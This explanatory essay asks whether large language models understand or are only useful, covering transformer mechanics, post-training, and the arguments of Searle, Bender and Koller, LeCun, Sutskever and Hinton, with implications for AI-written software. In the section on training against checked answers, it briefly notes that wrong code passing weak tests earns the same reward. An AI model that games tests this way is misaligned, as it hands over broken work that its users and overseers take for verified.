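# Whether large language models are intelligent or only useful, and what the answer implies for software built by AI

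## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions and do tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do tools that write software on request. Some researchers hold that the models understand language and reason with it, at least in part. Others hold that they are valuable tools that produce the kind of work people produce by thinking, without thinking themselves. According to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning determines what people can trust it to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

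Informed people can describe the same model in opposite ways. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted from The New Stack in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system as capable as people across most intellectual work. Brockman conceded that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

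The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, wrote the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the model was impressive. It had scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, and 99% when special software connected it to the test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment and worked from that. Marcus felt vindicated, because he has campaigned for nearly a decade for world models of this kind, which represent how a domain works and which a system uses to act in it. He still denied that the score proved AGI. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was, and he expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Both men accept that the model is a real advance,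 but they disagree about what that advance justifies expecting from it on other tasks.

As of December 2026, the leading models can carry out long and varied projects from short written requests. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild a 1941 literature course by W. H. Auden as an annotated website, which he thinks would have taken people months. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discusses an unreleased OpenAI model that has produced hundreds of papers of new mathematics. The same models fall short in ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

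### Three claims in one phrase

Sceptics often say that language models are useful but not intelligent. This statement combines three claims, and each needs separate support.

Hardly anyone now disputes that large language models are useful, and the best-known sceptics say so themselves. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that there is plainly a market for today's models but that they will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. He said this in *AI for the Real World* to Gamble, whose investment firm has a stake in LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, which is building a rival kind of system.

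Another objection is that the models lack some property that intelligence requires. Critics variously name understanding, reasoning or generality, while LeCun names the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions.

The last is that this lack limits what the models can do. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that some systems pass the bar exam and write code but do not deal with the real world, and that this is why nobody has a domestic robot or a fully self-driving car (Fortune, 2026).

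A language model might do a task well without understanding it, just as a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without understanding numbers. A critic who argues that a model will never do a task because it lacks understanding is also assuming that the task requires understanding, which may be true of some tasks and not others. LeCun, for example, makes an exception for coding and mathematics, because there the manipulation of symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". Someone could therefore accept everything he says about what models lack and still expect AI to write most of the world's code. It is less clear whether his exception covers all of building software, since a programmer also has to work out what people want from a program, and LeCun thinks that language models will never manage everyday common sense or planning.

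The dispute depends largely on what critics mean when they say language models lack understanding. If "understanding" means reliable success on unfamiliar tasks, a system without it will fail on some of them. But critics can only show that it is missing by pointing to such failures, so the word doesn't help predict them. Understanding might instead require a body and some care about how things turn out. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, lists both among the differences between people and language models. Language models have no body, but critics would need a further argument to show that only something with a body can write good software.

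The opposite slide, from usefulness to intelligence, is no safer. To see why, it helps to know how the models produce what they produce.

### How a language model works

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, all from a fixed list. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers learned in training that encodes what the token might mean.

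At this stage the vector for "bat" is the same in a text about caves as in a text about sport. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, which passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens. For every token, the network computes how relevant each earlier token is and updates the token's vector with a blend of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention allows the model to connect "it" with "class" in the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". Each layer runs many such operations in parallel, and some come to specialise, for instance in matching verbs to their subjects.

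After the last layer the network gives every token in its list a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" and a list of only four words, the network might give "deserved" a probability of 0.60, "expected" 0.30, "wanted" 0.09 and "grapes" 0.01. In training, the right answer is the word that came next in the original text. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word. It is about 0.51 (−ln 0.60) if the word was "deserved" and about 4.61 (−ln 0.01) if it was "grapes". An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to the loss, and a training program then adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) so that the true next word gets a slightly higher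 probability.

When the model is in use, there is no right answer to compare its prediction with. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it always picks the most likely token, the sentence always ends in "deserved", but if it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the sentence ends in "expected" about three times in ten. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this setting is part of the product, not the model, so one dull or odd answer is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

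Pretraining repeats this exercise over a huge body of text, often trillions of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had about 175 billion weights, and its successors are probably much larger. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of requests with good responses. They also have people compare several responses to the same request, and train the model towards the ones people prefer. As Lin stresses, this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter.

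Another kind of post-training needs no human judge. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result, code with tests, or a formal proof. The program passes or fails each attempt, and training makes the token sequences that passed more probable. An attempt unlike anything a person has written gets the same reward as a familiar one if it passes, so in this respect the model is no longer learning to imitate. However, wrong code also gets that reward if the tests are too poor to catch the error. The method works best where answers are easy to check, which fits Marcus's guess that Astra would do best in fields where a machine can verify the answer.

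Developers use such training to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of that text becomes input for the next step, so the text works much like scratch paper and allows more computation on a hard problem. Keller and Eisenmann, who put the word "reason" in quotation marks, report that writing out this text improves results on tasks involving logic and relations.

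A coding agent runs the model in a loop. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows the wrong day. The model writes a command to search the program's files, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a change to the code and a command to run the tests. When a test fails, the software adds the error message to the input, and the model tries again. In Lin's account, such a loop can work as a controller that makes decisions, although each call to the model is still a prediction of next tokens.

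Popular arguments rely heavily, probably too heavily, on the fact that pretraining rewards models for predicting tokens. Some conclude from this that models only predict tokens, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It leaves out post-training, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured eyes because they helped animals to survive and breed, but that does not explain how an eye works. Training does plausibly limit what a model can learn, and Millière and Buckner think it reasonable to ask whether a system trained only on text can represent the world. But they hold that the facts about training often cannot settle what a model is able to do, and that researchers then have to study the trained model itself.

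### Performance and competence

Researchers usually study a trained model by giving it tests. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability that testers want to learn about.

A system can perform well on a test without the competence the test is meant to measure. The Yale Review describes a neural network that sorted pictures of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often did. With language models, the usual worry is contamination, which means that the test questions were in the training data. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and far worse on later ones.

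Poor performance can also mislead. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment, published by Tomer Ullman in 2023, in which GPT-3.5 read a story about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was opaque, the model correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn, and he doubted that it could represent other people's beliefs at all. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated what a transparent bag implies. They attributed these errors to the model's weak knowledge of physical things rather than an inability to represent beliefs. That weakness was still real, and a user who relied on the model would have received the same wrong answer.

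These inferences are harder to make about language models than about people because the models have jagged abilities, meaning that they excel at some tasks but unexpectedly fail at similar or easier ones. Among people, skill at one task is often a fair guide to skill at similar tasks, and examiners implicitly rely on this. Bar examiners also assume that candidates have not memorised a large part of the internet. Even spectacular results can be interpreted in two ways. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) allowed that OpenAI's mathematics might be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software with no generality. Millière and Buckner recommend controlled experiments with material that the model cannot have seen, and direct study of the mechanisms inside the network that cause its answers.

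### Intelligence and consciousness

In this dispute, intelligence concerns what a system can work out and do, while consciousness concerns whether it experiences anything. One may exist without the other, since a machine could conceivably solve new problems and feel nothing, and an animal may feel pain and be poor at solving problems. Millière and Buckner treat reasoning and consciousness as separate topics, and Lin warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs, desires or moral standing. Brockman, Marcus and LeCun all argue about abilities. The word "understanding" blurs the distinction because some people use it for an ability and others for an inner state, and a few famous arguments, including John Searle's Chinese room, rely on both senses.

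### Four kinds of forecast about software

People who take sides on whether the models are intelligent also tend to take sides on what AI will build, but their forecasts concern different things. Some are about the share of code that AI writes, in one company or across the industry. Some are about whether coding agents will design, write and maintain large systems, such as a bank's payment system, without human programmers or anyone reading the code. Others are about personal software, which one person or a small group gets by describing it. Mollick, for example, asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console and got six working games from a single prompt. Still others are about generated interfaces, which are screens and controls that a model produces at the moment of use, so no developer has to build them beforehand.

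If the models lack understanding, that would matter more in some of these cases than in others. Mollick could see at once whether his games worked, and a bad one would have done him no harm. In a payment system, a misread requirement can go unnoticed for months, and if no person reads the code, the only safeguards are the tests and whatever understanding of the purpose the agents have. The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much depends on the models' understanding, because AI could write nearly all of the code while people still decided what every part was for.

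## The case that language models are useful but not intelligent

Sceptics who accept that language models are useful but deny that they are intelligent make arguments about what words mean to a model, how models learn, and what sort of thing a model is. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. The oldest would be just as strong if machines wrote perfect software, but some later ones imply that models will fail in certain situations, so experience can count against them.

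### Meaning

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, a reader infers that he did not eat it. Schank's program could make such inferences because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

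Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for choosing which symbols to send back based only on their shapes. He does not know that the batches are the restaurant information, a story and some questions, or that the people outside treat his replies as answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the program would not understand the story either, because it would do only what he does.

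Researchers at Berkeley objected, in what is called the systems reply, that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle also anticipated the objection that the man would now have two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English one includes the knowledge that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one includes only the knowledge that one squiggle follows another.

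This answer is probably weaker than the original story. It assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing in his head can, which is the point in dispute. Nobody has reliable intuitions, either, about what would be going on in a person who had memorised the billions of weights in a language model and could apply them in conversation. Searle does have a fair complaint, which is that his opponents' only ground for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese is the quality of its answers, when his original question was whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

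Searle gave much the same answer to people who proposed putting the computer inside a robot. If some of the Chinese symbols came from a television camera, and some of the symbols the man in the room sent out moved the robot's arms, the man would still only be matching shapes. By this argument, a body would not give the computer understanding, and neither would the rival systems Yann LeCun wants to build, as long as they too are programs on a digital computer. Searle believed a machine could think, because he regarded brains as machines, but he held that it would need causal powers like the brain's as well as a program.

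This argument does not limit what AI can build, so it gives no reason to expect language models to fail at large software projects. In the story, the answers are perfect by assumption, and a similar room could produce perfect programs for a bank.

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), took up the narrower question of how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, beyond what people read into them as they do with the symbols in a book. He compared the computer's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads to more words that need defining. Learning a first language this way looks impossible. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages, with difficulty, but they could draw on their first language and their knowledge of the world.

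Unlike Searle, Harnad thought the problem could be solved. A system could ground simple words in its senses, for instance by learning which features reliably distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and then use those words to define others. He suggested neural networks for learning the features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face a version of the same problem, even though they are neural networks. Their vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols in older programs, since words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But if a model learns only from text, those contexts consist only of other words.

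*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), a paper on natural language understanding, uses a thought experiment to illustrate what a system that learns only from text would get wrong. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and he learns to predict how B will reply to A. He also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. Eventually he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, posing as B.

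O may pass as B as long as A wants small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how B got on. O does not know what ropes and coconuts are, so he could not build it even if he had the materials. He remembers that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, and he sends that. A may well be satisfied, since she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about. His reply would expose him, but in the story the bear eats A before she notices. The paper also reports that GPT-2, a language model of the time, answered her plea with "You're not going to get away with this!"

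For language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, above all to what a speaker intends to communicate with it.
2. A language model learns only from linguistic form, that is, from strings of text.
3. Strings of text do not contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. Therefore a language model does not learn meaning, and it will eventually fail where a good response depends on connecting words with things.

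The octopus fails because he has had nothing but text, so the story depends on premise 2. If he had seen a rope, or learned whether his advice worked, he might not have failed. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, and they grant that a learner might pick up some meaning from data that link text to something else. They think no amount of extra text of the same kind would make a difference.

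The models people use today are not language models by that definition, because post-training adds people's judgements of answers and, for code, the results of running it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in reply that the human judgements give a model's internal states the right kind of connection to the world, so that those states can have meaning of their own. In their view, a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They do not claim that such a model understands anything.

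Programming languages show how much the extra training matters. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a Java program as the function it computes from inputs to outputs. They imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but has never seen a program run. They argue that this model could not work out what a program would do. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner equipped to interpret those tests could conceivably learn what Java means. Today's developers go much further by training models on whether their code passes tests. The argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that a model can learn what code does. It has more force when applied to what a customer had in mind, because even a program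 that runs perfectly may not be the one the customer wanted.

Premise 1 is controversial too. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that arguments of this kind work only if meaning depends on the outside world and on speakers' intentions. Some theories instead locate meaning in the relations between words, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. Other philosophers accept that meaning depends on the world but hold that a model's words can refer to things through the people who wrote its training text.

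Bender and Koller's argument that language models lack meaning has been a poor forecast of what the models can do. A reader commenting on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could correctly finish the sentence "Three plus five equals". Millière and Buckner note that a model can learn from text prediction alone to solve mathematical problems or to translate, which weakens the defence that current models are no longer pure. Bender and Koller had allowed that really accurate translation, learned without paired texts, would seem to contradict them, unless it turned out that translating does not require understanding. But a sceptic can say of any task a model masters that it does not require understanding. This protects the conclusion from counterexamples, but it also means that nobody can use the conclusion to predict what models will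 fail at.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. Bender's 2026 essay, also called *Stochastic Parrots*, repeats the original definition of a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, with no reference to meaning. According to Freire and colleagues, the phrase makes a point about training, which does not give a model the relation to meaning that people get from using language with one another. They say people misread the phrase when they take it to mean, as they often do, that the models have learned no internal structure.

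*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the criticism is wrong on some readings and right on others, which seems fair. The claim that models only repeat their training data is false, since Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text absent from that data and can memorise only a limited amount. The criticism is right if it means that nobody is trying to communicate with the model during pretraining, but this leaves open what the finished model can do.

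The parrot metaphor is more convincing as an explanation of why the models seem to understand. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warn that people tend to "impute meaning where there is none", as A did with the octopus. Freire and colleagues call this linguistic pareidolia, after the way people see faces in clouds. This tendency is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but a much weaker reason to distrust a program that passes its tests, because the tests do not depend on anyone's impression. A contributor to Startwords, a journal of digital humanities, is not troubled by the tendency, because historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose.

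Bender's statements give mixed support to the view that the models are useful. In 2020 she and Koller called what the models learn "very useful in applications", but the slides for a lecture by Bender (2023) at a Toronto children's hospital say that there are "almost no appropriate use cases" for the technology. Benjamin Riley, who runs a consultancy on human cognition and AI, is closer to the view that the models are useful but not intelligent. In his newsletter article *In defense of stochastic parrots*, he keeps the label and grants that the models are useful, but adds that their usefulness is the problem.

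### Learning

Many sceptics would rather not depend on a theory of meaning. They argue from the way language models learn:

1. Intelligence requires coping with situations unlike the ones a system has learned from.
2. People acquire this ability by acting in the world and finding out what happens, whereas language models learn mainly from text that people have written.
3. A system that learns in this way succeeds mainly where it has had many similar examples.
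4. Therefore language models are not generally intelligent, however well they do on familiar kinds of task.

In a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." LeCun still holds this view, though he makes an exception for code and mathematics. The Yale Review article says that training on text leaves out human curiosity, people's drives, and their constant intervention in the world to see what will happen. It also acknowledges that language, in the quantities developers now use, captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds.

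"Language alone" is an important limit on LeCun and Browning's claim. They could be right about systems that learn only from text but wrong about the many current models that also learn from images, or about coding agents, which can act on a computer and see the results, even if a computer is a small part of the world. Gary Marcus also objects to a particular design, one without explicit world models. Neither LeCun nor Marcus thinks that intelligence is beyond machines.

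Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create the technology, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, offers support for premise 3. He said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem was fundamental. Yet he also believes that they understand a good deal. In a 2023 interview, which The Yale Review also quotes, he said that a network learning to predict text learns a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. On his view, a system can understand the world to some extent and still adapt poorly to what is new, so poor generalisation would be a reason to expect failures but would not prove that the system lacks understanding.

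Millière and Buckner describe the sceptics' view in statistical terms, as the claim that models can interpolate but not extrapolate. Interpolating means handling a case that lies among many similar training examples, and extrapolating means handling one with few or none near it. A hairdresser's booking page would be an easy case of interpolation, because the web is full of booking pages. A program for a newly invented machine with odd rules might require extrapolation. The claim that models can only interpolate seems too strong. Researchers trained some models on text in which every verb stood next to its subject, and the models still matched verbs to subjects correctly when many words separated them. But this was a small, controlled case, and superficial changes to a task can still make a model's performance collapse.

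If language models do not reason in general, their success on many hard problems needs another explanation. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, attributes it to approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the training data include a vast number of written solutions, and training blends them into numbers that record how they resemble one another. The intermediate text that a reasoning model writes makes it more likely to produce the kind of steps that solved similar problems, and the model combines these into a plausible answer. Kambhampati compares this text to words people mumble to jog their memory, because what the words are hardly matters if they bring the right thing to mind. His experiments on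 chains of thought also suggest that the content of the intermediate text matters little.

The hypothesis fits the steady progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A model can succeed there by absorbing enough examples of what the steps look like, without learning a general method, because a checker can reject the attempts that go wrong. Kambhampati can therefore expect a great deal from the models wherever answers are easy to check. He said "We are in wondrous times" about an OpenAI reasoning model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026.

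Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would", and that it found the proof without help from proof-checking software. He also dismissed well-known results from Apple, in which reasoning models broke down as puzzles became more complex. He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards did not have it. Outsiders cannot fully check his account of the proof, because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought.

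The proof is hard to explain with Kambhampati's hypothesis. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model cannot have retrieved the solution, although it may have retrieved the parts. If "retrieval" includes choosing known ideas and assembling them into a proof that mathematicians had missed, it also includes much of what mathematicians do, and is no longer much of a limitation. The hypothesis is still useful for predicting that the models will be least reliable on tasks with few similar examples and no automatic check. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

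Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make a broader argument, which Freire and colleagues summarise. They grant that it may be possible to describe human thought as computation, but argue from complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve problems, that nobody can in practice recreate it by making machine-learning systems larger. Even if they are right about the full, open-ended range of human thought, a system could still write good software without being able to do everything a person can.

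Riley argues instead from neuroscience. In a November 2025 essay for The Verge, which Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes and summarises, he wrote that "human thinking is largely independent of human language". People who have lost the ability to use language can still reason. Riley therefore sees little reason to believe that improving models of language will lead to intelligence like ours. He adds that new ideas come from dissatisfaction with existing ones, as when Einstein developed relativity through thought experiments. In his view, an AI is never dissatisfied, so it can only rearrange old metaphors in interesting ways.

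Riley's evidence is about how human brains are organised, but his conclusion is about a different kind of learner. To reach it, he must also assume that no learner can learn to think from the written products of thinking, and the neuroscience does not show that. If thought and language are separate in people, then fluent language is poor evidence of thought, though people have relied on it for centuries. Descartes, for example, considered apt speech in every kind of situation the only sure outward sign of reason. But a correct proof or a working program is a different kind of evidence. Riley's remark about Einstein is consistent with a model doing any work that consists of recombining what people already know, which probably includes writing most commercial software.

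### A technology, not an agent

Arguments from meaning and learning are based on what language models lack compared with people. Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that this is the wrong comparison. They regard language models as cultural and social technologies. An account of the idea in The Yale Review groups the models with writing, the printing press, libraries, markets, bureaucracies and the internet. All of these let people use information that others have gathered and help them coordinate on a large scale.

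A doctor who looks up a rare disease in a library may save a patient's life. The credit belongs to the people who studied the disease and wrote down what they found, and nobody concludes that the library understands medicine. The argument extends this to language models:

1. A cultural technology stores, organises and passes on what people have worked out.
2. It can be extremely useful because those people were intelligent, without having any intelligence of its own.
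3. A language model owes its abilities to an enormous body of human writing, which it makes available in a new form.
4. Therefore the usefulness of a language model is no evidence that it is an intelligent agent.

Comparing a language model to a library explains usefulness without intelligence more directly than the other arguments do. It also accounts for the breadth of the models' knowledge, since a library covers more subjects than any scholar. On this view, it is odd to give a model an IQ test or use it as a therapist, because no one does either with a library. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to his own reading of textbooks. An article in The Yale Review argues that this defence would not work if people saw the model as a library. The article also traces part of the confusion to the name of the field. In the 1950s John McCarthy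 argued for "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". Some scholars who see AI in this way also expect it to affect society gradually, and call it a normal technology.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald have worked out what the view implies about meaning, and they call the result bibliotechnism. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a model's sentences have meaning only because they inherit it from the human text in the training data. New names are a problem for this account. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and give its parts names that no human author ever used for them, so there is no meaning to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if beliefs and intentions give the most workable explanation of a model's behaviour, then the model can be said to have them. That solves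 the problem of new names, but a model with intentions is no longer much like a library.

Training on checked answers weakens premise 3, because some of the resulting skill comes from trial and error rather than from anything people wrote. Coding agents also pose a problem for the argument because, unlike libraries, they test their own work and try again. Defenders could reply that markets and bureaucracies are cultural technologies too, and that a market produces something new when it arrives at prices nobody in it knew beforehand. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals people have set, with some freedom in how it does so, but without human-like intentions or responsibility. This seems a fair description of a coding agent, and it allows even for large programs that no person wrote, provided that people decide what the programs are for.

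### How far a language model resembles a calculator

Diehl argues in *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart* that language models handle words the way calculators handle numbers. Calculators excel at arithmetic but have no grasp of number theory. Searle had made a similar point with the adding machine, which he thought had no understanding at all, whereas he partially understood German.

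The comparison with a calculator holds in that good results alone do not show that a machine thinks. The user also supplies the meaning, since the calculator works the same way whether 7 × 8 is about chairs or euros.

The comparison with a calculator fails on trust. Engineers design a calculator's procedure and know why it gives the right answer, so someone who trusts it with one multiplication can trust it with the next. A language model's procedures come from training rather than design, and researchers still know only part of how they work. Researchers can test Diehl's claim that the models have no world model at all, and Freire and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained only on prediction developed internal states that track a game board, or places and times. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested AlphaFold,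 Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a closer comparison. It relies on statistical associations that nobody understands, and it seems to work. Even so, Mitchell wants right answers for the right reasons, because people need to trust the models in fields where checking is harder.

Cognitive scientists disagree about whether to call what language models have "knowledge". Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul propose the term "instrumental knowledge" for statistical connections that support useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. According to Freire and colleagues, Mariel Goddu and colleagues reply that the models do not know anything in the human sense, and that even this limited use of the word is dangerous because it misleads people about what the technology cannot do.

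The two machines also receive different kinds of requests. A calculator accepts only questions that the user has already made exact, such as 17 × 24, which has one right answer. A request to a language model, such as "Make a page where my customers can book appointments", has many acceptable answers and even more bad ones. The model has to decide what the request leaves out, such as what happens when two people choose the same time, or whether a customer may cancel an hour before.

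## The case that language models do understand and reason

A model that settles such questions sensibly seems to know something about customers and appointments. Many researchers think that it does, and that this knowledge is a modest form of understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT was released, in which about half of the language-processing researchers thought a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone.

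Proponents sometimes argue that training is likely to produce understanding. At other times they argue only that a sceptic's reason for ruling it out is unsound, which is easier to show.

### Prediction

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, accepts that a chatbot is a kind of autocomplete. But he argues that training a network to predict the next word really well forces it to understand, because to predict that well "you have to understand what's being said". The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes the remark in his blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023).

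Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, illustrated the same idea the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which Thompson transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and starts a sentence that will end with the criminal's name. To predict that name, a reader has to know who did it. Sutskever claimed that as a network gets better at predicting such words, it understands the text better. Huang added that guessing correctly would take a fair amount of reasoning about the characters and their intentions.

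Suppose the novel has eight suspects. A model that has learned only that a name comes next might give each of them a probability of 1/8, and its loss on the culprit's name would be about 2.08 (−ln 1/8). A model that has followed the clues might give the culprit 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it favours whatever in the network made the better guess possible.

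Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". People with hopes and motives wrote it, about a world that has its own regularities, and he thinks that a network that predicts text very accurately ends up representing the process that produced it. The argument has these steps:

1. Training rewards a model for every improvement in its predictions.
2. A model that captured what the text is about, and how its authors think, would predict the text better.
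3. Beyond some level of accuracy, a model cannot improve without capturing these things.
4. Today's models have passed that level.
5. Therefore they understand, at least in part, what the text is about.

An early result at OpenAI encouraged Sutskever. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Happy and angry customers write different things, so this information improved the network's predictions. Hinton traces today's models to a tiny one from 1985, which he described in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025. It stored no sentences, yet it could correctly complete sentences that were not in its training data, and it was small enough for people to examine the features it had learned. He considers its descendants the best model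 anyone has of how people understand language.

Premise 3 is the weak point. A commenter on Gelman's post asked how Hinton knows that understanding is the only way to predict well. Gelman answers that in research meetings he often works like a chatbot. Somebody describes a problem, it reminds him of something related, and he says that. His suggestions help people, sometimes more than working on the problem directly would. At other times he has to stop and reason carefully, which feels quite different. If a statistician can be useful for much of a meeting by shallow association, a network might be useful in the same way without ever reasoning carefully.

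Another reader replied with Herbert Simon's theory that people turn chains of reasoning into quick associations through practice. If so, Gelman's associations are useful because he has done years of careful thinking. This makes the line between association and understanding less sharp, but it does not show that a network's associations have a similar origin.

A model could guess the culprit in a detective novel without following the clues. It could learn that the culprit is seldom the first person the police arrest and is often somebody who seemed harmless, or it could have read a review that gives away the ending. Either would improve on a probability of 1/8, much as the network in The Yale Review's example used rulers to spot malignant skin lesions. Solving the case also does little to lower the average loss. Improving the loss on one name by 2 lowers the average over a novel of 100,000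 words by only 0.00002 per word, whereas learning grammar and common phrases helps with every sentence.

Supporters can reply that a grasp of motives helps a model predict far more than the last page, including who will lie to the detective and who will leave town, across the vast number of stories in the training text. A shortcut such as a rule about harmless-looking characters also fails when a novelist breaks it. To test which method a model uses, a researcher could write a new story, then change the clues to point to someone else while keeping every character's manner the same. If the model's answer follows the clues, it is not relying on that rule.

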